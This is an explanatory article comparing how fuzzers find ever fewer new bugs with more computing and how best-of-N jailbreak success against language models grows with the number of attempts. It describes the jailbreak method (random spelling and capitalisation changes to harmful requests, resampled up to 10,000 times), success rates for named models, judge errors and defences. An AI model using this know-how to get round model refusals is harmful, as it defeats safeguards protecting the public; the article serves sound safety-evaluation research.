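# The exponential cost of finding bugs by fuzzing and the scaling of best-of-N jailbreaks

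## Fuzzing, jailbreaks and repeated random attempts

Fuzzing tests software with a tool called a fuzzer, which runs a program on many randomly generated or altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. Best-of-N jailbreaking is a way to attack a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The attacker sends up to N random variations of one harmful request and stops at the first harmful answer. In both methods, each attempt takes little computation and most attempts usually fail, so success depends heavily on how many attempts someone can make.

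Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found that a fuzzer needs exponentially more computing to find each further bug. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that the success of repeated jailbreak attempts roughly follows a power law in the number of attempts. These results matter because anyone who tests a program or a model has to stop at some point, and an attacker may continue for longer.

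### What a fuzzer does

In the autumn of 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, dialled in to his office computer during a thunderstorm. Noise on the telephone line added garbage characters to what he typed, which crashed programs including text editors and network utilities. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a chapter from a textbook Miller co-wrote, describes how he turned the problem into a class project. Three teams tried it, and the one that succeeded crashed between 25% and 33% of the utility programs it tested on several UNIX systems.

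A tester needs a way to tell right results from wrong ones, which software engineers call an oracle. Building one usually takes a lot of work because somebody has to specify the correct output. Fuzzing uses a very crude oracle that passes any program unless it crashes or hangs. In the textbook's example, a Java compiler that printed the Gettysburg Address in Latin would pass. Such an oracle misses many errors but produces few false positives. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) puts the false positive rate of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, near zero. OSS-Fuzz has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016.

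The number of inputs a fuzzer needs depends heavily on what it can observe. For example, suppose a program reads four characters and crashes only on "bad!". It checks them one at a time, going on to the second only if the first is a "b", and so on. A blackbox fuzzer can't observe what happens inside the program. In the simplest case, it runs the program on four random characters, then tries again with four new ones. Each character can take 256 values, so there are 256⁴ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, and the fuzzer needs that many attempts on average. Böhme gave this example in a talk for Never Work in Theory and said his machine generates 4 billion such inputs in 6.3 seconds.

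A blackbox fuzzer can also randomly alter an existing input, called a "seed". Starting from the seed "bad?", it has to change the right one of four characters to the right one of 256 values, which takes about 1,000 attempts. But only a tester who already knew something about the bug would have supplied that seed.

A greybox fuzzer finds useful seeds by itself. It records which parts of the code each input reaches, and when an input reaches a new part, it keeps that input as another seed. Starting from random characters, it needs about 1,024 attempts to get the "b" into place. It then has two seeds to choose from, and only one of them helps, so the "a" takes about 2,048 more. The last two characters take about 3,072 and 4,096. The total is roughly 10,000 attempts, compared with 4.3 billion for the fuzzer that generates every input from scratch.

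The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing* runs much the same contest in code, with 30,000 inputs for each fuzzer and the seed "good". The blackbox fuzzer got past the first check but never the second; its best input was "bo". The greybox fuzzer kept "bo", then "baof", then "bad4u", and ended one character short of the crash. (Its alterations also insert and delete characters, several at a time, so Böhme's figure of 10,000 does not carry over exactly.)

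### Refusals, jailbreaks and judges

A language model learns from an enormous body of writing, some of it dangerous, so developers train it further to decline harmful requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the most common approach, in which people rate the model's answers and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. Developers can also give the model written refusals to imitate, or chains of reasoning that justify a refusal. In an example from *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), the model should decline "How do I shoot someone?" but answer "Where can I shoot a good photo?"

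This training gives the model a tendency to refuse harmful requests, but no line of code blocks a harmful answer the way a password check blocks entry. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three such training methods on three models and warned against treating any of them as a reliable defence.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The attacker might put the request in a role-play or a hypothetical scenario, or garble its spelling. The attacker's aim stays the same, but the change in form can be enough to stop the model from refusing. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly downloadable models on 264 harmful prompts, first plainly and then under eleven known kinds of jailbreak. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, though three of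 the models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, possibly because they had learned to recognise what jailbreaks look like. Developers train models on jailbreaks that have worked, and attackers then look for others.

The same request, worded the same way, can meet a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. A language model builds its answer piece by piece, normally drawing each piece at random according to probabilities it computes. Raising a setting called temperature makes less likely pieces more likely to be drawn, while at temperature zero the model takes the most likely piece. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often answers vary by putting 876 harmful requests, with no jailbreak applied, to four small models, twenty times each at various temperatures. The answers were sorted into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of the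 requests, depending on the model, drew more than one kind of answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, results differed across five runs for 5.1% of requests at temperature zero and 23.6% at temperature one.

These figures probably overstate the danger. In Larsen's closer study of the Llama model, much of the variation in responses came from requests for copyrighted text, where it is unclear whether an answer does any harm. Responses to requests about self-harm hardly varied. Still, a single run does not reliably predict how a model will respond over many runs.

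Jailbreak research also needs a judge, sometimes a person but more often another model, to decide whether an answer counts as harmful. The judge corresponds to a fuzzer's crash detector but is much less reliable. Judges also use different criteria. Some check whether the answer makes any progress towards the harmful request, while others assess how specific and convincing it is. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human verdicts on 400 answers. The best, JADES, agreed with the humans 92.3% of the time and classified 5.8% of failed attempts as successes. Maple and colleagues also found that model judges tend to call safe answers unsafe.

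### The chance of at least one success

Let p, the per-attempt probability, be the chance that one random attempt triggers a given bug or gets a model to answer a given request. For rolling a six with a fair die, p is 1/6.

The chance of at least one six in several rolls is easiest to find by way of its opposite. One roll misses with probability 5/6. Two rolls both miss with probability 5/6 × 5/6, about 69%, which leaves a 31% chance of at least one six. In general, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

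chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance of rolling at least one six with six dice is 66.5%. Böhme and Falk point out that this is about four times the chance with one die, rather than six times, because some throws produce more than one six and the extra sixes don't count. Adding another six dice raises the chance by only 22.3 percentage points, to 88.8%.

With a small p, such waste is negligible for a long time. Here is the formula for a bug that one input in a million triggers:

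| Attempts (n) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

In the first three rows, making ten times as many attempts multiplies the chance of at least one success by almost ten, because that chance is close to n times p. The growth slows as n approaches 1/p, which is a million here. At that point the chance is about 63% for any small p, because the chance that every attempt fails, (1 − p)ⁿ, is close to 1/e, or about 0.37. Further attempts can add at most another 37 percentage points.

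The formula assumes that p stays the same and that the attempts are independent. A blackbox fuzzer meets both conditions, but a greybox fuzzer doesn't, because each seed it keeps changes the chance that later inputs find a bug. Best-of-N jailbreaking resembles blackbox fuzzing because each attempt is a new random variation of the prompt that doesn't depend on earlier attempts. Its p averages over two sources of randomness, the choice of variation and the model's sampling. The sampling is random enough that a variation which has worked once works again only about 20% of the time, according to Hughes and colleagues.

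A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. A request with a 5% chance of getting an answer on each try will get one within ten tries 40% of the time and within a hundred tries 99% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* charts success rates "within 10 attempts" for prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material a model reads.

The same arithmetic applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly passes 5.8% of failed attempts, and its errors are independent, it will pass at least one of twenty failed attempts about 70% of the time. The figure may well be lower for a model that refuses flatly, since a flat refusal is easy to recognise. But the risk grows with every attempt, so Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged answer by hand.

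### Logarithmic axes, exponentials and power laws

The table runs from a thousand attempts to ten million, so the first three rows would crowd together at the left edge of an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent multiplying by the same factor, so 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 are evenly spaced. The chance of finding one particular bug follows an S-shaped curve on this axis. It stays near zero for a long stretch, climbs steeply around n = 1/p, and levels off just below 100%.

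Logarithmic axes also make it easy to tell two kinds of growth apart. In exponential growth, each fixed step in one quantity multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Suppose finding the first bug takes 1,000 inputs and each further bug doubles the total. Finding two bugs then takes 2,000 inputs, three takes 4,000, ten takes 512,000 and twenty takes about 524 million. Each doubling of the inputs finds one more bug. A graph of this is a straight line if the inputs are on a logarithmic axis and the bugs on an ordinary one, as in Böhme and Falk's graphs.

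In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies the other by a fixed factor too. Suppose y is 80 after one attempt and halves with every tenfold increase in attempts. It falls to 40 after 10 attempts, 20 after 100 and 10 after 1,000. The formula is y = 80 × N^(−0.30), where N is the number of attempts and 10^(−0.30) is about one half. A power law becomes a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic. Hughes and colleagues found such a line for the negative logarithm of the success rate, which shrinks towards zero as the rate approaches 100%.

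People are often tempted to extend straight lines of either kind. An extra inch to the right may represent ten times as much computing, and it takes experiments to find out whether the line continues that far.

### An attacker who tries a thousand times more

More than 1,300 open-source projects use OSS-Fuzz, and GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that serious vulnerabilities persist even in some that have been enrolled for years. Böhme and Falk begin with a similar hypothetical case, in which Google fuzzes its software for a month on 2.5 million machines and fixes the five critical bugs it finds. An attacker then runs the same fuzzer on 250 million machines.

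A tester of language models is in a similar position. Suppose she makes 1,000 attempts at one harmful request and the model refuses every time. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in 100,000, she had a 99% chance of seeing only refusals, and an attacker who makes a million attempts is almost certain to get an answer. If p is one in a billion, she would almost certainly see the same result, but the attacker would have only a one in a thousand chance of getting an answer. She cannot tell from her test which case she is in. When a test finds little or nothing, what can the tester claim about an attacker who makes a thousand times as many attempts?

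## Why each new bug costs a fuzzer exponentially more

What a tester can claim about a larger attacker depends on how quickly extra attempts find new bugs. For fuzzing, Böhme and Falk found that an attacker with twice as many machines can find the bugs the tester has already found in half the time. But finding just one bug the tester missed may take twice as many machines, and the bug after that may take another doubling.

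### The experiments

Böhme and Falk ran fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, which took more than four years of processor time. The programs came in three groups:

| Group | Programs | Lines of code | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Runs per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | 263 | 58.3 million | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
| Google's Fuzzer Test Suite | 25 | 2.0 million | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
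| Other open-source programs | 6 | 6.1 million | AFL | 96 hours (libxml2: 90 days) | 10 |

LibFuzzer and AFL are both greybox fuzzers. LibFuzzer tests part of a program through a short piece of code that someone has to write, and stops at the first crash. AFL runs the whole program from the command line. More than half of the processor time went to one program, libxml2, which AFL fuzzed ten times for 90 days each.

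Böhme and Falk removed all the seeds that OSS-Fuzz projects supply, because these were often so good that LibFuzzer had almost nothing new left to reach. They also left out programs that crashed or stopped yielding discoveries within the first few minutes. Their results therefore describe the early hours of a search better than its late stages, where an attacker has to start if a diligent tester has already fuzzed the program.

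Böhme and Falk counted "species", which can be anything distinct that a fuzzer discovers. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme had already taken the statistics that ecologists use to estimate how much a survey has missed and applied them to fuzzing. In Google's test suite, the species was the known vulnerability that each program contains. In the OSS-Fuzz programs, it was a run that ended in a crash. Böhme and Falk also counted "edges", which are jumps from one piece of code to another, and "features", which take into account how often an input makes each jump. For AFL, they counted the seeds it kept and the share of its coverage map that it filled.

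### Three empirical laws

Böhme and Falk drew three empirical laws from these data, which they observed but did not prove. One is that exponentially more machines find at most linearly more new species. They plotted the additional species against the number of machines on a logarithmic axis and fitted a straight line. They measured the fit with R², which is 100% when every point lies on the line.

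For the vulnerabilities in Google's suite, R² was 98.56% in one-minute campaigns with up to 256 machines, and 97.26% in eight-minute campaigns with up to 32. Each doubling of the machines added roughly one vulnerability. For the OSS-Fuzz programs, R² was 98.83% for crashes, 99.87% for features and 99.60% for edges. The attacker in the paper's opening example has 100 times as many machines as Google, which is fewer than seven doublings.

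Adding machines helps much more with rediscovering known bugs than with finding new ones. Ten times as many machines make the same number of discoveries in a tenth of the time. One machine took 5 hours and 55 minutes to make 166 of the OSS-Fuzz runs crash, and 512 machines would take less than a minute. For the vulnerabilities in Google's suite, the time fell from 5 hours and 40 minutes to less than a minute.

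The remaining law is that the chance of finding a particular bug within a fixed time rises in proportion to the number of machines, up to about the number expected to find it, and then levels off towards 100%. Böhme and Falk estimated this chance as the share of their twenty runs that found the bug within twenty seconds. On a logarithmic axis, most of their graphs had the S shape that the law predicts. Some bugs were much harder to find than others. A single machine found the bug in c-ares, a networking library, in all twenty runs, but no run found the ones in harfbuzz and lcms, even with the largest number of machines.

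### How many S-shaped curves make a straight line

If the chance of finding any given bug rises in proportion to the number of machines, it may seem odd that the total number of bugs rises so slowly. Böhme and Falk explain this by adding up the curves of individual bugs. Suppose a program has one bug that a random input triggers once in 10,000 tries, another that takes 100,000 tries on average, another that takes a million, and so on. The table gives the chance of having found each bug:

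| Average tries needed | After 100,000 inputs | After 1 million | After 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 63.2% | 99.995% | 100% |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.995% |
| 10 million | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| **Expected number of bugs found** | **1.74** | **2.74** | **3.74** |

At any moment, the fuzzer has almost certainly found the easy bugs and missed the rare ones, and only one or two bugs in between are uncertain. Running ten times as many inputs moves every percentage down one row, so the expected number of bugs found goes up by one. Each further tenfold increase adds one more, as long as rarer bugs remain. If the bugs lay closer together, with one for every factor of two, each doubling would find one more.

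The straight line depends on how the bugs' probabilities are distributed. The same sum with a different distribution also produces the jailbreak curve. Böhme and Falk tested this in a simulation where each bug had a 2^(−X) chance of turning up in the original campaign, with X a random number between 0 and 32. A bug's probability was therefore equally likely to fall in any factor-of-two range between 1 and about one in four billion. They ran the simulation five times each with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 bugs. The curve was S-shaped with a single bug and very close to a straight line with 1,000.

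The simulation shows that an even spread over many doublings is enough to produce the law. It can't show that real bugs have such a spread, and Böhme and Falk warn against reading it as a proof. They infer that real bugs are spread this way because the graphs of discoveries in the experiments look like the simulated ones.

They also name two cases in which the law fails. With only one bug left, there is no sum of curves, and doubling the machines nearly doubles the chance of finding it until that chance is substantial. The law also fails if all bugs are equally likely to be found. If there are 1,000 bugs, each triggered by one input in a million, a thousand inputs find about one of them, 10,000 find about ten, and 100,000 find about 95. Up to that point, each further bug takes hardly more inputs than the first. The search slows down only when most of the bugs have been found, as it does for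 someone who needs the last few cards to complete a collection. The exponential growth in inputs needed per new bug therefore comes from the enormous differences in how likely bugs are to be triggered, not from random testing by itself.

### Simulated machines and real ones

Böhme and Falk recorded when a single machine made each discovery, then divided those times by the number of machines they wanted to simulate. Their most striking result, that 512 machines cut six hours to 42 seconds, was therefore calculated by assuming that discovery time falls in proportion to the number of machines. The same calculation would give 42 seconds for any program, whatever the fuzzer found. The assumption is reasonable for a blackbox fuzzer, but it needs testing for a greybox fuzzer.

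The law about new bugs has more evidence behind it, but it describes running time rather than the number of machines. Böhme and Falk plotted what one machine had found after six hours as the result for eight machines running for 45 minutes. The OSS-Fuzz graphs therefore cover only a factor of eight, and over such a short range a high R² is weak evidence. The power law N^0.3 would also fit a straight line on these axes with an R² of about 99%, but over a factor of 256 its R² would be only about 95%. So the 98.56% for one-minute campaigns in Google's test suite is more informative, although the OSS-Fuzz fits are slightly better.

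Dividing the times also assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly and without overhead. Böhme and Falk tested how much this matters by running up to 32 fuzzers at once. When greybox fuzzers shared every new seed, extra machines helped a great deal. When each kept its own seeds, 32 greybox fuzzers gained little more from the extra machines than 32 blackbox fuzzers did. Since sharing has some overhead in practice, Böhme and Falk concluded that their figures understate the computing power needed to find a new bug.

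An experiment with real machines suggests that they may overstate it. In *UniFuzz*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran AFL on twelve programs, using up to 128 cores in parallel, and compared each result with that of a single core given the same total computing time. The parallel version reached 1.09 times as many paths through the code with 4 cores, and 1.28 times as many with 128, even though coordination should have put it slightly behind. Coordination took only about 0.4% of the time.

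The explanation is that AFL doubles the number of alterations it will try on a seed when that seed leads to a new path. On one core, only the first seed to reach a path gets this doubling, but on many cores, two seeds can reach the same path at about the same time and both get it. In a test on the program readelf, Zhou and colleagues counted 1,501 such doublings in the parallel version and 544 on the single core. They suggest that the result "might threaten" the exponential law.

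It does undermine the assumption that 128 machines for an hour are equivalent to one machine for 128 hours. A 28% lead may matter more than it sounds, since a single core whose progress is slowing could need a long time to catch up. But the advantage over a single core grew by less than a fifth while the number of cores grew 32-fold, which makes the curve a little steeper without changing its general shape. The gain was also an average, and four of the twelve programs showed no clear benefit. In some cases, 128 busy cores did worse than 64 busy cores with another 64 idle, because the busy cores competed for memory and other resources.

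### Bugs in one program and bugs in many

LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, so each run finds at most one bug. When the line for Google's suite goes up by one in the graphs of vulnerabilities and crashes, LibFuzzer has found the first bug in another program, not a second bug in the same one. The experiments therefore show that bugs in different programs vary enormously in how hard they are to find. Böhme and Falk had to rely on measures of code coverage to study successive discoveries within one program.

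*Empirical analysis and modeling of black-box mutational fuzzing* (Zhao and Liu, 2016) looked at many bugs in the same program. Zhao and Liu traced about 4,000 crashes from their blackbox fuzzer to 363 distinct bugs. A few bugs caused many of the crashes, and most caused only a handful. For the six programs with more than 20 bugs, they ranked the bugs from most to least likely and modelled each bug's probability as a power law in its rank. The exponent was 2.21 for ffmpeg, a video tool, and 3.53 for jpegtran, an image tool.

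In Zhao and Liu's model, with ffmpeg's exponent, finding 20 bugs takes between four and five times as many runs as finding 10. If each further bug doubled the total, as in Böhme and Falk's model, it would take 1,024 times as many. Both models predict diminishing returns, and Böhme and Falk also use the term "power law" for their bugs. But they describe each bug as half as likely as the one before it, so the probabilities fall much faster down the ranking than in Zhao and Liu's model.

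The data are not enough to tell which model is closer to the truth. Zhao and Liu could not run the usual tests of fit, because a bug that ranks 20th among those found might rank 100th among all that exist. Instead, they chose each exponent so that a simulated campaign would find as many bugs as the real one, then compared the two curves of discoveries over time. The curves agreed well for five of the six programs, but part of that agreement comes from matching the totals in advance.

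The choice of model matters most in long forecasts. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) drew on an analysis of the same 363 bugs, assumed that the discovery rate falls as a power law, and projected that decline over ten years. In this projection, blackbox fuzzing finds almost nothing after a few months, while three other scenarios still yield new vulnerabilities at the end of the ten years.

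A third kind of curve levels off altogether. *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, an analysis by a Microsoft data scientist, groups together bugs that are equally likely to be found. Each group adds a curve that rises steeply at first and flattens once the fuzzer has found most of the group's bugs. The analysis assumes that neither the program nor the fuzzer changes, and that no bug crashes the program on more than about a tenth of inputs. A single group fitted real fuzzing data reasonably well, and three fitted it almost perfectly.

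This account and the one in which the line rises for ever both add up the same kind of curve. The total found from three groups of bugs, each much rarer than the last, can look like a straight line on a logarithmic axis until the third group runs out. Every real program has a finite number of bugs, so the line must eventually flatten, but it is hard to know when. In an older study that Microsoft cites, 500,000 inputs were enough to crash most of the Windows file readers that crashed at all, yet one fuzzer's results showed no sign of levelling off after 27 million inputs.

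Microsoft's analysis also explains why a fuzzer's past results may not predict its future ones. Suppose a program has two equally large groups of bugs, and those in one group are far harder to find. For a long time, the discoveries will follow the curve of the easy group and seem to approach half the true total. No method of extrapolation can correct this error until the fuzzer has run long enough to start finding the harder bugs, because before then they do not appear in the data.

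The probability of finding a bug also depends on the fuzzer, so a bug that is extremely rare for one fuzzer may be common for another. Microsoft points out that after a sophisticated fuzzer has tried millions of inputs, a new one written in five lines of code can find many more bugs. Practitioners who responded to Böhme and Falk similarly said that better fuzzers would help more than extra machines. The exponential law holds only for an attacker who uses the same fuzzer as the tester.

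### Uneven progress in greybox fuzzing

Böhme and Falk's model describes a blackbox fuzzer, but their data come from greybox fuzzers, whose odds of finding a bug change as they save new seeds. The simpler blackbox process produces similar graphs, but the model doesn't predict how a greybox fuzzer will behave.

The results for AFL fit the straight line less well than those for LibFuzzer. In three of the six programs, the number of seeds kept rose in a straight line with an R² above 97%. In the other three, each doubling of the machines added fewer seeds than the one before. Coverage usually gained even less from added machines. For wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines covered no more in 45 minutes than eight did. Böhme and Falk's wording allows for this, since their law predicts linearly more species "or less".

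The wording does not account for libxml2, where coverage suddenly began growing faster. To find out why, Böhme and Falk ran AFL for 90 days, the equivalent of 2,880 machines for 45 minutes. The graph consisted of two straight segments, each with an R² above 99%. Extending the first segment would have underestimated later coverage. The change may have come from a saved input that let AFL reach a new part of the program, but the data don't identify the cause.

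Such jumps are common in longer records. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) plotted the discoveries in projects with more than 200 bugs and found that many came in bursts separated by long quiet periods. OSS-Fuzz sharpens the bursts by giving more computing power to targets where the fuzzer is reaching new code. Averaging over many programs and runs hides this unevenness, so the smooth lines for groups of programs are a poor guide to the next discoveries in any one program.

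### Later tests and forecasts

Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied much longer campaigns than most of those in the 2020 paper. They ran 30 week-long campaigns on each of five programs using AFL++, a successor to AFL. They then estimated the coverage rate, the number of new pieces of code the fuzzer reaches in each 15-minute interval. The rate fell in roughly a straight line when plotted over time with both axes logarithmic.

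This partly supports the law. If the total grows by a fixed amount with every doubling of time, the discovery rate must fall in inverse proportion to time, so a campaign that has run ten times as long makes discoveries a tenth as fast. On logarithmic axes, that is a line with a slope of exactly −1. A shallower slope would mean that the total grows as a power law, as in Zhao and Liu's model, and a steeper one would mean that it levels off. Liyanage and colleagues fitted a separate slope to each campaign, so their straight lines are compatible with all three.

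They mainly wanted to forecast the coverage rate. The usual formulas from ecology assume fixed probabilities, so they give wrong estimates when the fuzzer learns from its own discoveries. They call this problem adaptive bias. To correct for it, they cut the record of a campaign into shorter stretches, within which the probabilities change less, and shuffle the intervals in each stretch. The shuffled record resembles that of a blackbox fuzzer. They estimate the coverage rate from it by counting the pieces of code that appear in only one or two intervals, then extend a straight line through the estimates.

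For four of the five programs, the error was usually at least ten times smaller than the older method's. Some forecasts extended three times as far ahead as the campaign had already run. But the forecasts were still rough. Liyanage and colleagues predicted when the rate would fall to a chosen level, and at the predicted time the actual rate differed from that level by a median of 37% to 143%, depending on the program.

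Forecasting the total can be easier than forecasting the rate, because a large part of the total is already known. In *STADS*, Böhme forecast the share of one program's code that AFL would cover up to 24 hours later, and came within one percentage point in eight of eleven cases. But the ecologists whose method he used normally advise against forecasting further ahead than twice the length of the existing record. Estimating the most code a fuzzer could ever reach is even harder. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have had few programs for which they know the true maximum. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) identifies adaptive bias as the obstacle to accurate estimates.

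All of this applies to programs that don't change, but most software does. In *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions on 878 projects. OSS-Fuzz tests most of these projects once a day while developers keep changing the code. It found a bug in 36% of projects in the first session, 20% in the second and less than 5% by the 26th. The rate then settled at around 2% and declined only slightly over more than 2,000 sessions. If discoveries had followed the logarithmic law after the 26th session, the thousandth would have been almost 40 times less productive than the 26th.

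New code probably explains most of the difference. Every change can introduce new bugs, and some of them will be easy to find. Shirai and colleagues cite a study in which recent changes accounted for 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found. They also cite a seven-day experiment on unchanging programs in which coverage grew logarithmically, whereas in their own data the median coverage across projects grew closer to linearly. Within individual projects, however, the median correlation between coverage and the number of sessions was only 0.006. In mbedtls, an encryption library, the fuzzers kept reaching about the same number of lines while the program grew, so the share of the code they tested steadily fell.

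## How best-of-N jailbreaking improves with more attempts

Böhme and Falk counted bugs, and a fuzzer can keep finding more for a very long time. Jailbreak researchers usually measure the share of a fixed list of harmful requests that a model answers. In December 2024, Hughes and colleagues reported how this share grows when the attacker can try each request up to N times. The attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, is the expected share of requests that get at least one harmful answer within N attempts. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ASR@N rose from 41% at 100 attempts to 78% at 10,000.

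### The experiment

Hughes and colleagues took their requests from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of 510 descriptions of harmful behaviour, guided by the usage policies of four AI companies. Two hundred of these are "standard" requests, which need no picture or background document, and Hughes and colleagues used the 159 in the test set. Mazeika and colleagues designed some of the other requests so that a search engine would be of little help, but they did not require this of the standard ones. A successful jailbreak here therefore means that the model failed to refuse, not necessarily that the attacker learned anything hard to find.

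In the text version of the attack, each attempt randomly changed the spelling and capitalisation of the request but left it readable. In the image and audio versions, attempts varied how the written words looked or how the spoken words sounded. Hughes and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request for text and 7,200 for images and audio, usually sampling responses at temperature 1.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the answers. Automatic filters removed some common false alarms, such as answers that only repeated the request, and the researchers reviewed the remaining flagged answers by hand. They counted an answer as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if the information was incomplete.

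The manual review matters because automated judges can flag harmless answers as harmful. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) ran a similar attack on smaller models and checked 500 answers from one of them in a blind human audit. Only 14% of the answers flagged by one automated judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. A success curve based on the first judge alone would mostly have counted harmless answers.

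Reviewing answers afterwards probably made some of the final success rates too low. Each run stopped as soon as the automated judge flagged an answer, so if a person later overruled the judge, the request counted as a failure even though it had attempts left.

The figures for smaller numbers of attempts have a different problem, because they come from reshuffling existing attempts rather than from new runs. Hughes and colleagues averaged over 100 reshuffles because running the whole attack many times would have cost too much. If a model first answered a request on attempt 200, reshuffling gives that request a 50% chance of success within 100 attempts.

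This probably makes the early part of the curve too high. Suppose each attempt at a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, so the true chance of success within 100 attempts is 9.5%. If the first success happens to come early, on attempt 200, the estimate rises to 50%, but if it comes late, on attempt 3,000, the estimate falls only to about 3%. The figure at 10,000 attempts doesn't have this problem because it is a count of the requests Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered, which was 124 of 159.

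### Success rates in late 2024

Hughes and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 159 requests once each, in plain wording, and it answered one of them (0.6%). After 10,000 variations of each request, it had answered 78% of them, and GPT-4o had answered 89%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with its optional safety filter switched off, had the lowest rate of the eight text models, at 50%.

Many successes came early. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered more than half of the requests it eventually answered within the first 100 attempts, but Gemini 1.5 Pro answered only 22% of its own that soon. Depending on the model, attacks with images succeeded on 25% to 88% of requests, and attacks with audio on 59% to 87%.

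Best-of-N jailbreaking also worked on models that reason at length before answering. In an online discussion of the paper, Hughes and colleagues reported a success rate of 69.2% after 3,000 attempts for o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The rate for GPT-4o mini was close to 90% after the same number of attempts. The version of the paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 adds o1, a larger reasoning model, to the list of jailbroken systems.

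Newer models have since replaced all of these. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 28 October 2025 and Claude 3 Opus on 5 January 2026. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027. The success rates therefore describe the models of late 2024, and nobody can now extend the Sonnet curve by sending that model more attempts through Anthropic's service. How success grew with more attempts is of more lasting interest than the rates themselves.

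### The fitted law

A success rate can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep rising by the same amount with every tenfold increase in attempts, as a count of bugs can. The success rate against GPT-4o mini rose 21 percentage points between 100 and 1,000 attempts, to 85%, and another rise of that size would have brought it to 106%.

Hughes and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting the negative logarithm of the success rate. With natural logarithms, this quantity is 2.3 when the success rate is 10%, 0.69 at 50%, 0.11 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. It can keep shrinking for ever without the success rate passing 100%. When both axes were logarithmic, the results for most models lay close to a straight line, which corresponds to the power law

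−log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b).

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a and b are specific to each model and type of input. The constant a sets the height of the line. In principle it gives the success rate of a single attempt, but Hughes and colleagues left the first few points out of their fits, so their values of a are not measurements of that rate. The exponent b sets how steeply the line falls. Multiplying the number of attempts by ten divides −log(ASR@N) by 10^b.

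When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(ASR@N) nearly equals the share of requests the model has not yet answered. At a success rate of 93%, for example, it is 0.073, and the unanswered share is 0.07. In that range, under the law, the unanswered share falls as a power of the number of attempts.

This table gives the success rates of text attacks on six models, with a value of b calculated from the rates at 100 and 10,000 attempts:

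| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | 0.47 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | 0.25 |

Hughes and colleagues say the slope is consistent for many models and the height varies much more. Three of the six slopes here are close together, but the full range is wide enough that halving −log(ASR@N) takes about four times as many attempts against GPT-4o mini and about 16 times as many against Gemini 1.5 Pro.

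A defence can help by raising a or by lowering b. If it doubles a and leaves b at 0.28, the attacker needs about 12 times as many attempts to reach any given success rate. If it lowers b instead, the multiplier grows with the number of attempts the attacker would have needed without the defence.

Hughes and colleagues attacked a model defended by circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own output when its internal state is heading towards a harmful answer. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests, compared with 94% for an ordinary Llama model of the same size. In the online discussion, Hughes and colleagues said that circuit breaking had changed the slope of the curve "a bit" as well as its height. They expected input and output filters to change the slope much more, but had not yet tested this.

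GPT-4o's curve bent slightly downwards instead of staying straight, so success grew a little faster than a power law. Claude 3 Opus's curve levelled off at large N, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the runs that false alarms had cut short.

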